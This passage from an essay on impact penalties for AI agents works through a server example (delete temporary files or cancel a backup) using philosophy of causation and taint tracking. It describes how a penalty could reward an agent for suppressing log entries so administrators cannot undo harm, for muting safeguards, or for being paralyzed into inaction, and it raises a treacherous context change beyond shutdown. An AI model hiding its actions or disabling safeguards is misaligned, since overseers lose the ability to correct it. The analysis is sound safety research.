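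The penalty can leave the agent's choice unchanged even when the counts differ. It reverses the order of two options only if λ times the difference in their counts is greater than the difference in their rewards. A and B differ by 10 points of reward, so a small difference in their counts may have no effect. But B and C have equal rewards, so a difference of one variable decides between them. If B happened to reach three distant atoms that C missed, the agent would cancel the backup because of them.

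### Small models and detailed ones

An agent can only count the variables in some model of the world, and most models leave out nearly everything. Suppose the agent's model contains the server's files, its settings, the amount of free space and the lines of the log. B touches 40,000 files, the free-space figure and one log line. C touches one setting and one log line, and A touches only a log line. (The backup that never runs under C adds nothing, because a missing copy is not a physical trace, which is a difficulty of its own.) With λ at 0.0001, the scores are:

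| Option | Task reward | Count in the small model | Score | Count in the physical model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0 | 1 | −0.0001 | N | −0.0001N |
| B: delete temporary files | 10 | 40,002 | 5.9998 | N | 10 − 0.0001N |
| C: cancel the nightly backup | 10 | 2 | 9.9998 | N | 10 − 0.0001N |

In the small model the penalty does affect the choice, but it favors the option that loses the data. This is because it counts the things an option touches, and a single setting can matter more than 40,000 temporary files. The count would work better in the Sorcerer's Apprentice, where the brooms multiply and touch more things as the harm grows. A count in a small model can therefore detect harm that takes a lot of activity, but it tends to miss harm caused by one small change.

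The result also depends on how the model divides the world into variables, even when the server is physically the same. If the model treated the folder of temporary files as one variable, B's count would fall from 40,002 to 3, and the two options would have almost equal counts. If it also listed each of the next thirty nightly backup jobs as a separate variable that C switches off, C would have the higher count and the agent would choose B.

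Yudkowsky warns that the penalty may seem to work in training because the agent's model is still small, with only a few causal links leading from each action. When the agent later learns more physics and realizes that everything it does affects everything within reach, all the counts become equal and the penalty stops having any effect. By then, the agent may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down. Arbital calls this a treacherous context change, meaning that a design which looked safe in training fails once the agent's circumstances or abilities change.

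The disk-space example is a partial exception, because the penalty gives the wrong answer even before the agent learns more physics. Learning more would improve matters slightly, since the penalty would then rank B and C equally instead of favoring C. The warning applies where the small-model count was useful, as it might be with the brooms.

However, a more capable agent may not predict with a more detailed model. Pangu-Weather, an AI weather system, consists of four neural networks that move the forecast forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each network with tiny changes to the starting weather. The changes grew slowly in the 24-hour network and rapidly in the 1-hour network, much as in a physics-based simulation. But the 24-hour network's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour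 network's for only 2.0 days.

They found the same trade-off in a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at longer intervals. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that leaving out fine detail helps explain why AI forecasts are so accurate.

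An agent that wants good forecasts may therefore have a reason to keep a coarse model, and the counts need not become equal as it gets more intelligent. But it could also learn, without simulating any molecules, that every action it takes disturbs the atmosphere. Today's language models can already explain the butterfly effect. Whether the counts become equal then depends on whether the penalty uses everything the agent knows or only the model it uses for forecasting.

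A coarse model may not prevent saturation. *Seeding Chaos* (Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues, 2018) found that any difference between two runs of a weather simulation spread to all the model's variables at many times the speed of sound. The cause seems to be how the program approximates the equations on a grid. A count of changed variables would therefore reach its maximum before real air could have carried the disturbance across the simulated region. The designer could ignore changes below some size, but the penalty would then depend on the size of the changes as well as their number.

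Another way to keep the counts unequal is to compute them outside the agent, from a list of variables that doesn't grow as the agent learns, such as the server's files, settings and log lines. This avoids Yudkowsky's context change, but it brings back the problem he raised about lists of bad side effects, since the agent may learn to affect something the list omits.

Arbital also considers counting only the effects the agent can foresee. A lightning strike that the agent arranges would count, but a hurricane that happens to follow a year later would not. The counts then differ again, because almost all of the disturbed air is unforeseeable in detail. Yudkowsky worries that this rule confuses what the agent knows with what happens in the world. An agent that released a poison into a river might incur no penalty for the victims if it could not tell who they would be.

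## Does measuring the size of each trace help, or does it stop the agent from acting?

Counting traces gives a log entry and a broken window the same weight. The natural fix is to weight each trace by how much of a conserved quantity, such as energy, it involves. Dowe treats every contribution as a cause, however small, but a penalty could give small contributions small weights. Writing the log entry takes about two billionths of a joule, so it would add almost nothing to the penalty.

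The size of a trace is sometimes a good guide to harm. Salmon argued in *Causality and explanation* that conservation of momentum helps explain why a baseball breaks a window but the air molecules hitting it do not. A penalty on momentum or energy should also work fairly well for other harms from smashing, crushing or burning things. For this reason, the fingertip penalty that Huang and colleagues gave their robot hand made sense.

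Measuring traces in joules works much less well on the server. A 145-gram baseball moving at 40 meters per second carries about 116 joules. Deleting the temporary files (option B) is equivalent to about a hundred such baseballs, and cancelling the backup (option C) is equivalent to fewer than two.

### The scores in joules

With energy as the measure, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{joules}$$

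At λ = 0.01, B scores 10 − 0.01 × 12,000 = −110, while C scores 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 8. The table also shows the scores for a smaller and a larger value of λ.

| Option | Joules | Score at λ = 0.0005 | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 50 | −0.025 | −0.5 | −5 |
| B: delete temporary files | 12,000 | 4 | −110 | −1,190 |
| C: cancel the nightly backup | 200 | 9.9 | 8 | −10 |

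C beats B at every positive λ because it earns the same reward with 11,800 fewer joules. As with the count, the lost data add nothing to C's total. C also beats doing nothing when λ is below about 0.067, since 10 − 200λ is then greater than −50λ. Above that value, the agent does nothing. No value of λ makes it delete the temporary files, although this is the only option that frees the space and keeps the data safe. This is a worse result than when the agent counted every variable in the physical world, because B and C tied then.

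A designer would normally find λ by trial. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a cautious method: start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes its task. This assumes that the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, doubt that this always holds. They imagine a designer who lowers the setting a million times with no result, then lowers it once more and sees the agent go straight from inaction to dangerous behavior.

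The server behaves this way. As λ falls from 1, the agent does nothing until λ reaches 0.067, and then it cancels the backup. The designer would probably stop there, because the disk has enough free space in the morning and nothing looks wrong for a week. Naiff and Goel make the related point that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't, so the designers may not notice that they have left the safe range.

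### Why a high setting stops useful work

Armstrong and Levinstein want the task reward to have an upper limit, so that a large enough reward can't outweigh a huge penalty. When the penalty is measured in joules, this also limits how much energy the agent will use. An agent that can earn at most 10 points will never use more than 10/λ joules beyond what idling uses. To protect the backup, λ has to be above 0.067, which leaves the agent less than 150 joules, or what a 60-watt bulb uses in two and a half seconds. Most useful work on a server takes more than that, so the agent is paralyzed by a penalty on heat that any useful action must release.

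Improbable disasters can make this worse, because joules have no upper limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of starting a fire that releases ten trillion joules would add 10,000 joules to an option's expected total, nearly as much as all the heat from B. Arbital describes a similar problem with a proposed penalty written as a fraction. In some imaginable universes, the denominator came very close to zero, so the penalty became enormous. An agent with this penalty would have spent all its effort on making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller. Arbital's rule is that the penalty must not grow faster than its probability shrinks, and measuring in joules doesn't guarantee this.

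Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, used an energy penalty in training a two-wheeled robot that has propellers to help it climb steps. With its propellers off, the robot never climbed a 6-centimeter step. They did not expect the robot to discover climbing from an energy penalty alone, so they taught it to climb first and added the penalty afterwards. In simulation, it cleared at least one step in 52.6% of attempts with no penalty, 39.8% with a penalty weight of 4, and 11.8% with a weight of 8.

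The penalty did save energy. Among attempts that climbed exactly one step, average use fell from 740 joules with no penalty to 505 at the highest penalty weight. Li and colleagues compared only attempts with the same number of steps, because a robot that climbs less would otherwise look efficient. An impact penalty doesn't correct for this, so a robot that stays at the bottom gets the lowest penalty.

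The right weight also depends on the machine. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) reports that a single weight rarely works at every walking speed for a four-legged robot, so it measures energy relative to how much the robot moves. Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tried a similar method on a larger robot. At a weight of 0.5 the robot sank into a crouch, with too little torque to hold itself up, although a smaller robot had walked stably at weights up to 1.0. Likewise, on a server that used twice as much energy for everything, the agent would stop acting at a λ of 0.033 instead of 0.067, even though its actions had the same effect on the files.

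These results don't show that every energy penalty leads to paralysis. In *LoComposition* (2026), another four-legged robot learned to walk at every weight tested, though higher weights discouraged it from spending energy on difficult ground. Li and colleagues also found a weight they were happy to use on a real robot. But robot designers want to save energy itself, since batteries run down, whereas an impact penalty uses energy as a proxy for harm. A designer can find a good compromise for an impact penalty only if using more energy usually means doing more harm.

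### Whose energy counts?

The energy an action uses often doesn't match the size of its effects. In his 1873 essay *Determinism and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell listed small events with great consequences, such as a spark that sets fire to a forest and a word that starts a war. The spark supplies hardly any of the fire's energy, which was already stored in the wood. Similarly, the command that cancels the backup takes little energy to send but determines what a much larger system does. An action can also use a lot of energy and achieve very little. The highest-energy run that Li and colleagues recorded on their real robot used 1,788 joules while the robot was jammed against a step, whereas successful climbs in their main test used 823 joules on average.

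A designer could count only the energy the agent's own machine uses, but then a forest fire would add nothing to the penalty for the spark that started it. Or the designer could include all the energy released later along the causal chain. The fire would then count in full, but so would the energy of every wind and storm that the action disturbed. Every option disturbs the whole atmosphere, so these enormous totals would be nearly equal, and any remaining differences would depend on chance changes in the weather. The penalty might also be no higher for steering a storm into a city than for letting it stay at sea.

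The penalty can't follow only the energy that came from the agent. Once warm air from the server mixes with the air in the room, no measurement can show which joules came from the server. Particles can also be impossible to follow. Salmon cites Richard Feynman's point that when two identical particles collide, nobody can determine, even in principle, which outgoing particle is which incoming one.

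The same energy also passes through many interactions on its way out of the building. If every exchange adds to the penalty, tracking the heat for longer has the same effect as raising λ. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the penalty counts the full heat at seven successive exchanges. C then scores 10 − 7 × 0.01 × 200 = −4, while doing nothing scores −3.5, so the agent that used to cancel the backup now does nothing.

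Other physical measures, such as the mass displaced, have similar problems. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, and within a billion years the planets' orbits shift noticeably. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that a meaningful measure has to reflect which changes people care about.

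### Ignoring small, distant or late traces

Suppose a designer tries to fix the joule measure by penalizing only the joules beyond the first 1,000. This helps with paralysis, because C now scores 10 at any λ. But the agent then always cancels the backup, even at λ = 0.1, where the original penalty would have kept the data safe. If the first 12,000 joules are exempt, B and C tie again. Because B always releases more joules than C, no threshold can put B ahead, and neither can a cap, a square root or any other rule under which the penalty never falls as joules increase.

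Some designers of language-model agents use a similar allowance for tool calls, such as searches or commands to other programs. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets the allowance at 1.5 times the number of calls in a known correct solution, so a task that needs four calls gets six before any penalty applies. This prevents the penalty from discouraging legitimate work, but the designer has to know in advance what the work requires. In the server example, the designer would have to know that deleting the files takes about 12,000 joules, and an allowance that large would also cover cancelling the backup.

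*LightSearcher* (2025) sets the allowance at the fewest searches the agent has needed to reach a sufficiently accurate answer, and penalizes only searches beyond that number. This is sensible when the answer's accuracy is all that matters. On the server, however, the successful option that uses the least energy is cancelling the backup. The allowance would be 200 joules, so C would incur no penalty and B would be penalized for the 11,800 joules it uses beyond that. Dividing joules by the amount of space freed, much as the robot designers divided energy by movement, would also favor C, because both options free the same amount.

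The designer could instead apply a threshold to each trace separately, but would then have to decide what counts as one trace. A molecule of air at room temperature has about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules of kinetic energy, so a threshold of a billionth of a joule would exclude all of B's heat if each molecule counted as a trace, and none of it if the warm air as a whole did.

Salmon wrote that "pragmatic considerations determine the level of analysis" in practical investigations. For most purposes, someone explaining a broken window can treat the baseball's flight as a single process and ignore its collisions with air molecules, but explaining why a spinning ball curves requires including those collisions, though only statistically. An investigator can choose the level to suit the question, but a penalty's level has to be fixed before anyone knows which question will matter. A penalty that excludes everything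 the size of a molecule will also exclude a leak of poison gas, because each molecule of the gas carries as little energy as a molecule of air.

A discount for time or distance is easier to justify, since traces spread forever and a designer has to stop counting them somewhere. With a discount of 1% a year, the planetary orbits in Armstrong's example would no longer matter. But a leak from a nuclear waste store a thousand years from now would count only about 1/23,000 as much as the same leak today. A fixed time window is worse in this respect because, as Naiff and Goel point out, it misses any harm that appears after the window closes. The right rate or window depends on how much the designer cares about later events, which can't be derived from physics.

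None of this changes the result on the server, where B and C both release their heat within minutes of the agent's decision. A discount could also change when and where the agent acts. The agent could reduce its penalty by scheduling a harmful step for next month or sending its work to a distant data center. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) reports similar behavior in a walking robot. The designers rewarded the robot for being at its target at the end of a run, penalized walking more than standing, and discounted later rewards and penalties. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run, so the designers had to add a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

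### Exempting some traces

Another approach is to list traces that don't count. If the designer exempts all waste heat, none of the joules in the example count, B and C both score 10, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. It also has no reason to avoid overheating a server in a sealed cabinet. If the designer exempts only the heat from deleting temporary files, B scores 10 and C scores less, so the agent makes the right choice. But to write this exemption, the designer must already know that deleting temporary files is harmless, and it would then be simpler to tell the agent to delete them.

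Armstrong and Levinstein need exemptions as well. One of their measures compares the world with the AI turned on to the world with it off, using a huge number of broad variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka. They exclude the AI's own electricity use, which the joule penalty relies on entirely, because they consider it too directly connected with whether the AI is on. The electricity use of a whole county could be included, provided the AI's share is lost in the noise.

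They also consider exempting the content of the AI's messages, so that it can give useful advice without a penalty. The penalty would still limit the AI's other effects on the world, but it would not make the messages safe. A server agent acts by sending commands, so exempting them would also exempt the command that cancels the backup.

Arbital discusses a broader rule that exempts from the penalty everything that follows from completing the task. If an AI painted cars pink, the rule would exempt people noticing the new color, which seems right. But if the AI had used self-replicating pink nanomachines, the rule would also exempt their continued spread. People are happy with the first consequence and not the second. If the designer has to specify which consequences are acceptable, the impact penalty is no longer the simple substitute for human values that it was meant to be.

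Arbital looks for a rule that doesn't depend on values and suggests exempting effects that most ways of doing the task have in common. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the color, and only a few release nanomachines. Likewise, nearly every way of freeing disk space releases some heat, but few involve cancelling a backup. This seems the most promising exemption for the server. However, what counts as "most" depends on how one lists the ways, and the rule compares what the agent did with what it could have done instead, a comparison the process-based penalty was supposed to avoid. Arbital also questions the exemption because an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some.

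### Subtracting the traces of doing nothing

Subtracting the 50 joules that even an idle agent releases from every option doesn't change the agent's choices at any λ, because it raises every score by the same 50λ. Doing nothing then scores 0, B scores 10 − 11,950λ and C scores 10 − 150λ. The agent still cancels the backup when λ is below 0.067 and does nothing when λ is above it.

Subtracting a larger amount can change the agent's choice. The joule figures so far leave out the heat from the backup job. Suppose the job releases 30,000 joules and the designer measures all the heat the server gives off overnight. The total is 30,050 joules if the agent does nothing, 42,000 under B and 200 under C. If the penalty applies to any difference from doing nothing, whether more heat or less, B's difference is 11,950 joules and C's is 29,850. At λ = 0.0005, B scores about 4, doing nothing scores 0 and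 C scores about −5, so the agent chooses B and deletes the temporary files.

This works only because the designer now compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which makes it a dependence-based penalty measured in joules. It also works partly by luck. If the backup job released only 5,000 joules, C would differ from doing nothing by 4,850 joules and B still by 11,950, so the agent would cancel the backup again. The comparison shows that a job didn't run, but joules are a poor measure of how much the job mattered.

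### The incentive to leave fewer records

An agent penalized for its traces has a reason to leave fewer records, because each record is a trace. If traces are measured in joules, skipping a log entry directly gains the agent 2 × 10⁻¹¹ points at λ = 0.01, which matters only if two options are otherwise equal. If traces are simply counted, the entry and its thirty backup copies each add as much to the penalty as anything else the agent touches.

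The response to a record can add far more to the penalty than the record itself. Suppose that under option C an administrator reads the log and restarts the backup, which releases 30,000 joules. If the penalty includes energy released later along the causal chain, C's score at λ = 0.01 falls from 8 to −292. An agent that could cancel the backup without leaving a readable entry would still score 8, so the penalty would reward it for preventing people from undoing the harm.

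This is an inference from the scoring rule, and nobody appears to have tested it experimentally, but others have raised related worries. According to Arbital, an AI told to paint cars pink with as little impact as possible should not obscure people's vision to keep them from noticing. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that news of an AI's action might, on its own, spread and influence later research and policy. If that news counts as impact, an agent can lower its penalty by preventing the report.

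They also explore the idea that an undetectable action has low impact. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, they argue, that person probably had very little impact. One of their measures therefore depends on how much later evidence an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had been turned on. They also suggest putting the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is active. Hiding the AI's activity makes sense if the aim is to compare two nearly identical worlds, but overseers need to know what the agent is doing.

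A penalty can also discourage an agent from checking before it acts. An agent could look for another copy of the project's data before cancelling the backup, but the search would use energy and add lines to the log. *Synthesize and Reward* warns that a penalty that allows no spare calls punishes legitimate information-gathering too harshly. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) says that strong penalties early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

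The designer could have a separate system write the log and exempt its entries from the penalty. This would remove the agent's reason to hide the entries, but it would create an exempt channel of the kind Armstrong and Levinstein describe. Administrators act on what they read in a log, so an agent that could influence the wording of the entries could influence the administrators without being penalized for the entries.

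## Can the penalty count harmless traces and still miss the harm?

The data lost when the agent cancels the backup (option C) add nothing to a process-based penalty, however it counts or weighs traces, because weighting can only change how much existing traces contribute. Process theories of causation have the same difficulty whenever harm occurs because something failed to happen.

### Omission, prevention and double prevention

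Dowe gives examples involving a man's medicine. If the man doesn't take it and dies, his death follows from an omission, something that did not happen. If he takes it and survives, taking it is a prevention, because it stopped him from dying. If someone hides the medicine and he dies, the case is what Hall calls double prevention, because hiding it prevented the man from doing something that would have prevented his death.

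Option C is also a double prevention, because the agent prevents a backup that would have prevented the data loss. The agent's command changes a setting in the scheduler, the program that starts jobs at fixed times. At night the scheduler reads the setting and doesn't start the backup. The process that destroys the data begins separately, in the main disk's worn bearing. No energy or momentum passes from the backup job to the lost data, because the job never ran.

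In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) discusses a very similar real case. The Skelton brothers were riding to another town to kill a man named Ross, and someone sent a telegram to warn him. A judge named Tally then telegraphed the operator in Ross's town not to deliver the warning. The operator obeyed, and the Skeltons killed Ross. The judge's telegram kept the warning in the telegraph office, but it exerted no force on the killers or Ross.

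In the server case, the heat released under either B or C makes the main disk's failure a trace of the agent's action. A defender of the penalty might say that this registers the harm after all. But the link would exist whether or not anyone had a backup, so it doesn't reflect the harm. Under B, the agent releases sixty times as much heat near the same disk, and the data survive. A penalty that relied on this link would treat B as the more harmful option.

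Kistler describes a similar problem in biology. Suppose one type of brain cell clears away debris that a second type would otherwise have cleared. A process theory seems to explain why only the first type caused the clearing, since those cells passed energy and momentum to the debris. But physical transmission happens nearly everywhere, so the second type passes something to the debris as well.

A perfect rule for relevance would not help here. It would remove the stray heat and the log entry from C's total, since neither mattered to the loss, but it could not add the cancelled backup, which did matter, because no process connects it to the loss. The rule would also remove B's harmless heat, so B and C would tie again. Hitchcock's examples involve the opposite problem, connections that don't matter.

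### Are disconnections causes?

In *Disconnection and Responsibility*, Schaffer (2012) argues, against the legal philosopher Michael Moore, that absences can be causes. Beheading someone kills them by stopping blood from reaching the brain, so Moore has to deny that beheading can cause death. Moore also needs a two-part theory of responsibility, because negligent people are responsible for harm that, on his view, they did not cause.

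Schaffer's best-known example is a gun. As Skow describes it, a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring in a cocked gun. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, the spring uncoils, and a striker hits the cartridge. The trigger therefore works by preventing the sear from preventing the spring's release. If double prevention were never causation, pulling the trigger would not cause the gun to fire. Double prevention also occurs in muscles, where calcium stops a protein from blocking contraction, and in the bacterium *E. coli*, where lactose disables a protein that keeps certain genes switched off. Woodward says that genetics textbooks treat the *E. coli* case as causation.

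The philosopher David Armstrong took the opposite view, writing that omissions are "not part of the real driving force in nature" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and that only positive factors make a situation develop as it does. Dowe agrees, and argues that intuitions can't settle the matter because they vary between cases with the same structure. People readily say that someone who held a woman's head under water caused her death, although she died from a lack of oxygen, but few would say that a person caused the death of some penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark attack.

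Dowe also suggests that people might confuse the two relations because it is often hard to tell whether a mechanism involves an absence. Smoking, for instance, might lead to heart disease by stopping some normal process that keeps diseased cells in check. Absences are also as useful as causes for most purposes, since people can bring them about to achieve something and can cite them as evidence or in explanations. Dowe concludes that the distinction is important only in metaphysics. On Dowe's view, then, a designer whose purpose is the practical one of keeping data safe does not need to separate absences from causes.

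Skow takes a position in between. He thinks a double prevention is causation if it interrupts something that was already holding the outcome back, as the sear was holding back the spring, but not if it blocks something that had not yet started. If the agent switched off a fan that had been keeping a disk cool, and the disk overheated, that would be an interruption. Cancelling the backup blocked a job that had not begun to protect anything, so on Skow's view the agent did not cause the loss.

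Skow argues in part that causes should be connected to their effects through a series of neighboring events. The sear touches the spring, but a blocked rescuer can be hundreds of miles from the person who needed help. This makes interruptions easier for a process theory to include. Skow also suggests, though he places little weight on this, that harming someone by blocking is morally closer to allowing harm than to causing it, a distinction that would probably matter little to the owner of the project data.

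The designer can leave this dispute open. If Schaffer is right, a theory based on conserved quantities misses many causes. If Dowe is right, the theory is correct about causation, but a penalty on causation alone would be too narrow.

### Dowe's definition of prevention

Dowe accepts that prevention and omission matter, and he defines them under the name "quasi-causation". On his definition, A prevented B if A happened, B did not, and some other event or fact x met two conditions:

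- **P1:** A interacted causally with the process due to x.
- **P2:** If A had not occurred, x would have caused B.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone bumps a billiard table, so a rolling ball misses the pocket. The bump (A) interacts with the ball (x), and without the bump the ball would have gone in (B).

P1 concerns only what actually happened, but P2 is a counterfactual. Dowe acknowledges this, describing quasi-causation as "essentially the mere possibility of genuine causation". His account of prevention therefore needs counterfactuals, even though his theory of causation does not.

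On the server, A is the agent's command, x is the nightly schedule and B is the copy on the second disk. The command altered the schedule, which satisfies P1. Without the command, the schedule would have led to a copy, which satisfies P2. A further step, which Dowe calls prevention by omission, links the missing copy to the lost data. The missing copy explains why nobody restored the data because, if there had been a copy, someone could have restored them from it. The explanation linking the agent's command to the harm therefore includes two counterfactuals.

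If a designer drops P2 and penalizes the agent whenever it interferes with a process and the usual result fails to appear, the penalty will be the same whether or not the interference made a difference. Suppose the backup job's password had expired, so that the job would have failed anyway. The agent sends the same command, no copy appears, the disk fails and the data are lost, just as before, but the command made no difference. Hall makes the same argument about a fighter pilot who protects a distant bomber by shooting down an enemy. If the enemy's base had been planning to order him home, the enemy would have posed no threat and the bombing would not have depended on the shot, even though the shot, the flight and the bombing would all have been exactly the same. A measure of the connecting processes can't detect this difference, because it lies in an order that nobody sent.

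Another attempt to avoid counterfactuals replaces each absence with whatever was there instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version of this idea to Reiber. The missing copy would then be the free space on the second disk, which is physically real. But that space was free before the agent acted, so the agent's command didn't produce it. The space matters only because a copy would otherwise have filled it, which is again a counterfactual.

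The definition needs more counterfactuals when there is more than one possible preventer. Suppose an administrator would have cancelled the backup if the agent had not. P2 is then false, because there would have been no copy even without the agent's command. The encyclopedia therefore adds an alternative to P2, under which A still counts if, without A, something else would have happened and prevented B. A process-based penalty was attractive partly because it would still apply to an agent when something else would have done the same thing. For preventions, it loses this advantage unless the designer also considers what the administrator would have done.

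Dowe has another alternative for cases in which two preventers both act, as when someone bumps the table and then also knocks the ball with an elbow. Under this clause, A counts if x would have caused B had neither A nor some other event C occurred. On its own, the clause would let in irrelevant events. For example, if neither the log entry nor the cancellation had occurred, the backup would have run, so the log entry would seem to have helped prevent it. Dowe relies on P1 to exclude such events. But writing the log entry releases a little heat, some of which reaches the circuits that run the scheduler, so the entry arguably satisfies P1 too, and mere connections cause trouble even in a definition designed for absences.

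### Schaffer's criticisms of the definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two criticisms that Schaffer made of this account. One concerns the phrase "would have caused" in P2. Dowe's theory defines causation only for the actual world, but P2 is about causation in a world where things went differently. On David Lewis's influential account of counterfactuals, that world may also have to depart slightly from our laws of nature, so our conservation laws would probably not hold in it. A theory that defines causation by conserved quantities would then be hard to apply. Dowe answered that "it's BYO semantics of counterfactuals", meaning that readers can bring whichever account they prefer. The encyclopedia calls this answer unsatisfactory.

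An engineer could partly avoid this criticism by simulating the server twice under the same physical laws, once with the command and once without it. However, the engineer would still have to decide what the agent does in the second run. It might do nothing, delete the temporary files or ask an administrator for advice, and the penalty could differ in each case. An engineer who supplies an account of counterfactuals therefore also has to choose a baseline, which the process-based penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

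Schaffer also argues that Dowe's account undermines itself. According to Dowe, quasi-causation plays the same role as causation in explanation, decisions and inference. If so, "causation" seems a better name for a broader relation that covers both than for Dowe's narrower one. Whether or not this criticism is strong against a theory of physical causation, it is strong against a penalty, because a penalty exists to influence an agent's decisions.

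### Including these harms or leaving them out

A designer who wants the penalty to cover the lost data has to include something like P2. This reintroduces counterfactuals, even if someone finds a way to separate relevant traces from irrelevant ones without them.

The designer would then have to decide how many absences to include. Hall points out that if every absence an event depends on is a cause, then the causes of his typing include the absence of a meteorite strike on his house and the absence of an interruption by the President. Similarly, the server agent would be to blame for not replacing the worn bearing and for not making a third copy of the data. Doing nothing would carry a large penalty, and the agent might start intervening everywhere to reduce it.

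People usually limit blame for omissions by appealing to norms. In an example reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byron promises to water his neighbor's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Another neighbor, Chris, made no promise and doesn't water it either. It sounds natural to say that Byron's failure caused the plant's death, but not that Chris's did. A designer could likewise list the agent's duties and penalize only failures to perform them. But such a list depends on what people expect of the agent, so the penalty would again depend on human values.

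The designer could instead exclude harms that come about through absences. Excluding pure omissions may be reasonable, since few people want a file-cleaning agent to be penalized for every failure it could have prevented. But cancelling a backup is something the agent does. If the penalty ignored preventions as well, the agent could mute a smoke alarm, delete a warning before anyone read it or lock out the technician coming to replace the disk. It would be penalized only for the small amount of energy each command used, however serious the fire or data loss that followed.

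The penalty is especially likely to miss the harm from disabling a safeguard, because most safeguards work by preventing something. The designer could give the agent a list of safeguards it must not change, and on this server a rule against changing the backup schedule would rule out option C. But that rule would also stop the agent from cancelling a backup job whose data were already safe elsewhere, and the list would not protect any safeguard the designer had forgotten to include.

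## What has happened in computer systems that track every influence?

For more than two decades, security researchers have built software that follows an input's influence through a computer, which is the first half of what a process-based penalty must do. People use these tools to investigate intrusions and find bugs. None of them scores an agent, so they offer only indirect evidence about penalties. But their designers encountered mere connections early and tried several ways to remove them.

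### Following a label through a program

Dynamic taint tracking attaches a label, called a taint, to data from a chosen source and passes the label on as the program runs. Suppose a short program on the server lets the agent choose how many nightly backups to keep, at 40 gigabytes each. The table shows what a simple tracker does when the agent sends the number 7.

| Line | Instruction | What the tracker does |
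|---|---|---|
| 1 | nights = number sent by the agent | labels "nights" |
| 2 | kept = nights | copies the label to "kept" |
| 3 | space = kept × 40 | labels "space", because the calculation used a labelled value |
| 4 | backup = on | adds no label, because "on" is part of the program |
| 5 | if space = 0, then backup = off | adds no label |

Al-Saleh and Crandall explain in *On Information Flow for Intrusion Detection* (2010) that the label can be a single bit attached to each byte or word of memory. Most trackers label the result of a calculation if any of its inputs has a label. If a program multiplied a labelled number by zero, the result would still get the label, even though it would be zero whatever the agent had sent. Like a causal process, the label shows that something from the source arrived, but not whether it made a difference.

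Programs also use numbers to look things up. To convert text from one character set to another, a program can treat each character as a position in a table and read the entry stored there. The result depends on the original character, even though the program never copies that character into it. A tracker can catch this dependence by labelling whatever the program reads from a labelled address. This rule is called pointer tainting, since a pointer is a value that holds a memory address. Al-Saleh and Crandall report that when trackers apply such rules everywhere, "every object in the system quickly becomes tainted", and the labels then carry no information. This is the saturation argument applied to a single machine. The trackers that stayed useful mostly left lookups out, or followed them only in particular applications.

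In 2009 Asia Slowinska and Herbert Bos criticized pointer tainting. According to a 2010 rebuttal, *Tainting is not pointless*, they argued that it has serious and inherent problems with both false positives and false negatives. The paper responds that many of their arguments apply to using pointer tainting to analyze malicious software, but not to using it to protect a program's memory from corruption. A likely reason is that memory protection needs to check only a few places, such as the address a program is about to jump to, so stray labels elsewhere do less harm. Someone analyzing an unfamiliar program has no such short list of places to check, and neither does a designer who wants a penalty to cover side effects that nobody thought of.

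*Minemu* (Bosman, Slowinska and Bos, 2011) later reduced the slowdown that tracking causes from the usual factor of about ten to between 1.5 and 3. This makes tracking more practical, but even a fast tracker needs a rule for when to pass a label on.

Al-Saleh and Crandall tried replacing the yes-or-no label with a number. Each byte in their system carries an estimate of how many bits of information it holds about the source, starting at 8 for a byte that has just arrived from the network. The total grew out of control when a program wrote a value once and read it many times, because each reading spread more taint. It also grew out of control in loops. If a value with 3.5 bits of taint controls a loop that runs 1,000 times, the loop can produce 3,500 bits of taint. They therefore multiplied the taint by 0.99 at each reading or test, which limits the loop's output to 350 bits. They chose 0.99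 and other settings through extensive testing, aiming to keep the system stable but as sensitive as possible.

The system's readings matched the researchers' intuitions about how much information was flowing, and they wanted only a useful approximation. As a penalty, though, it would have the same fault as the discounts for time and distance. Taint fades according to how often a program reads a value, and programs often read important values more. If the server's scheduler read a labelled backup setting once an hour, the setting would have only about 18% of its taint left when the main disk failed a week later. A setting that nothing ever read would keep all of its taint.

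### Dependence explosion

Taint tracking follows individual instructions. A method with less overhead uses the audit log, in which the operating system records events such as a program reading a file, starting another program or using a network connection. An investigator can join these events into a graph and trace a suspicious file back to its possible sources.

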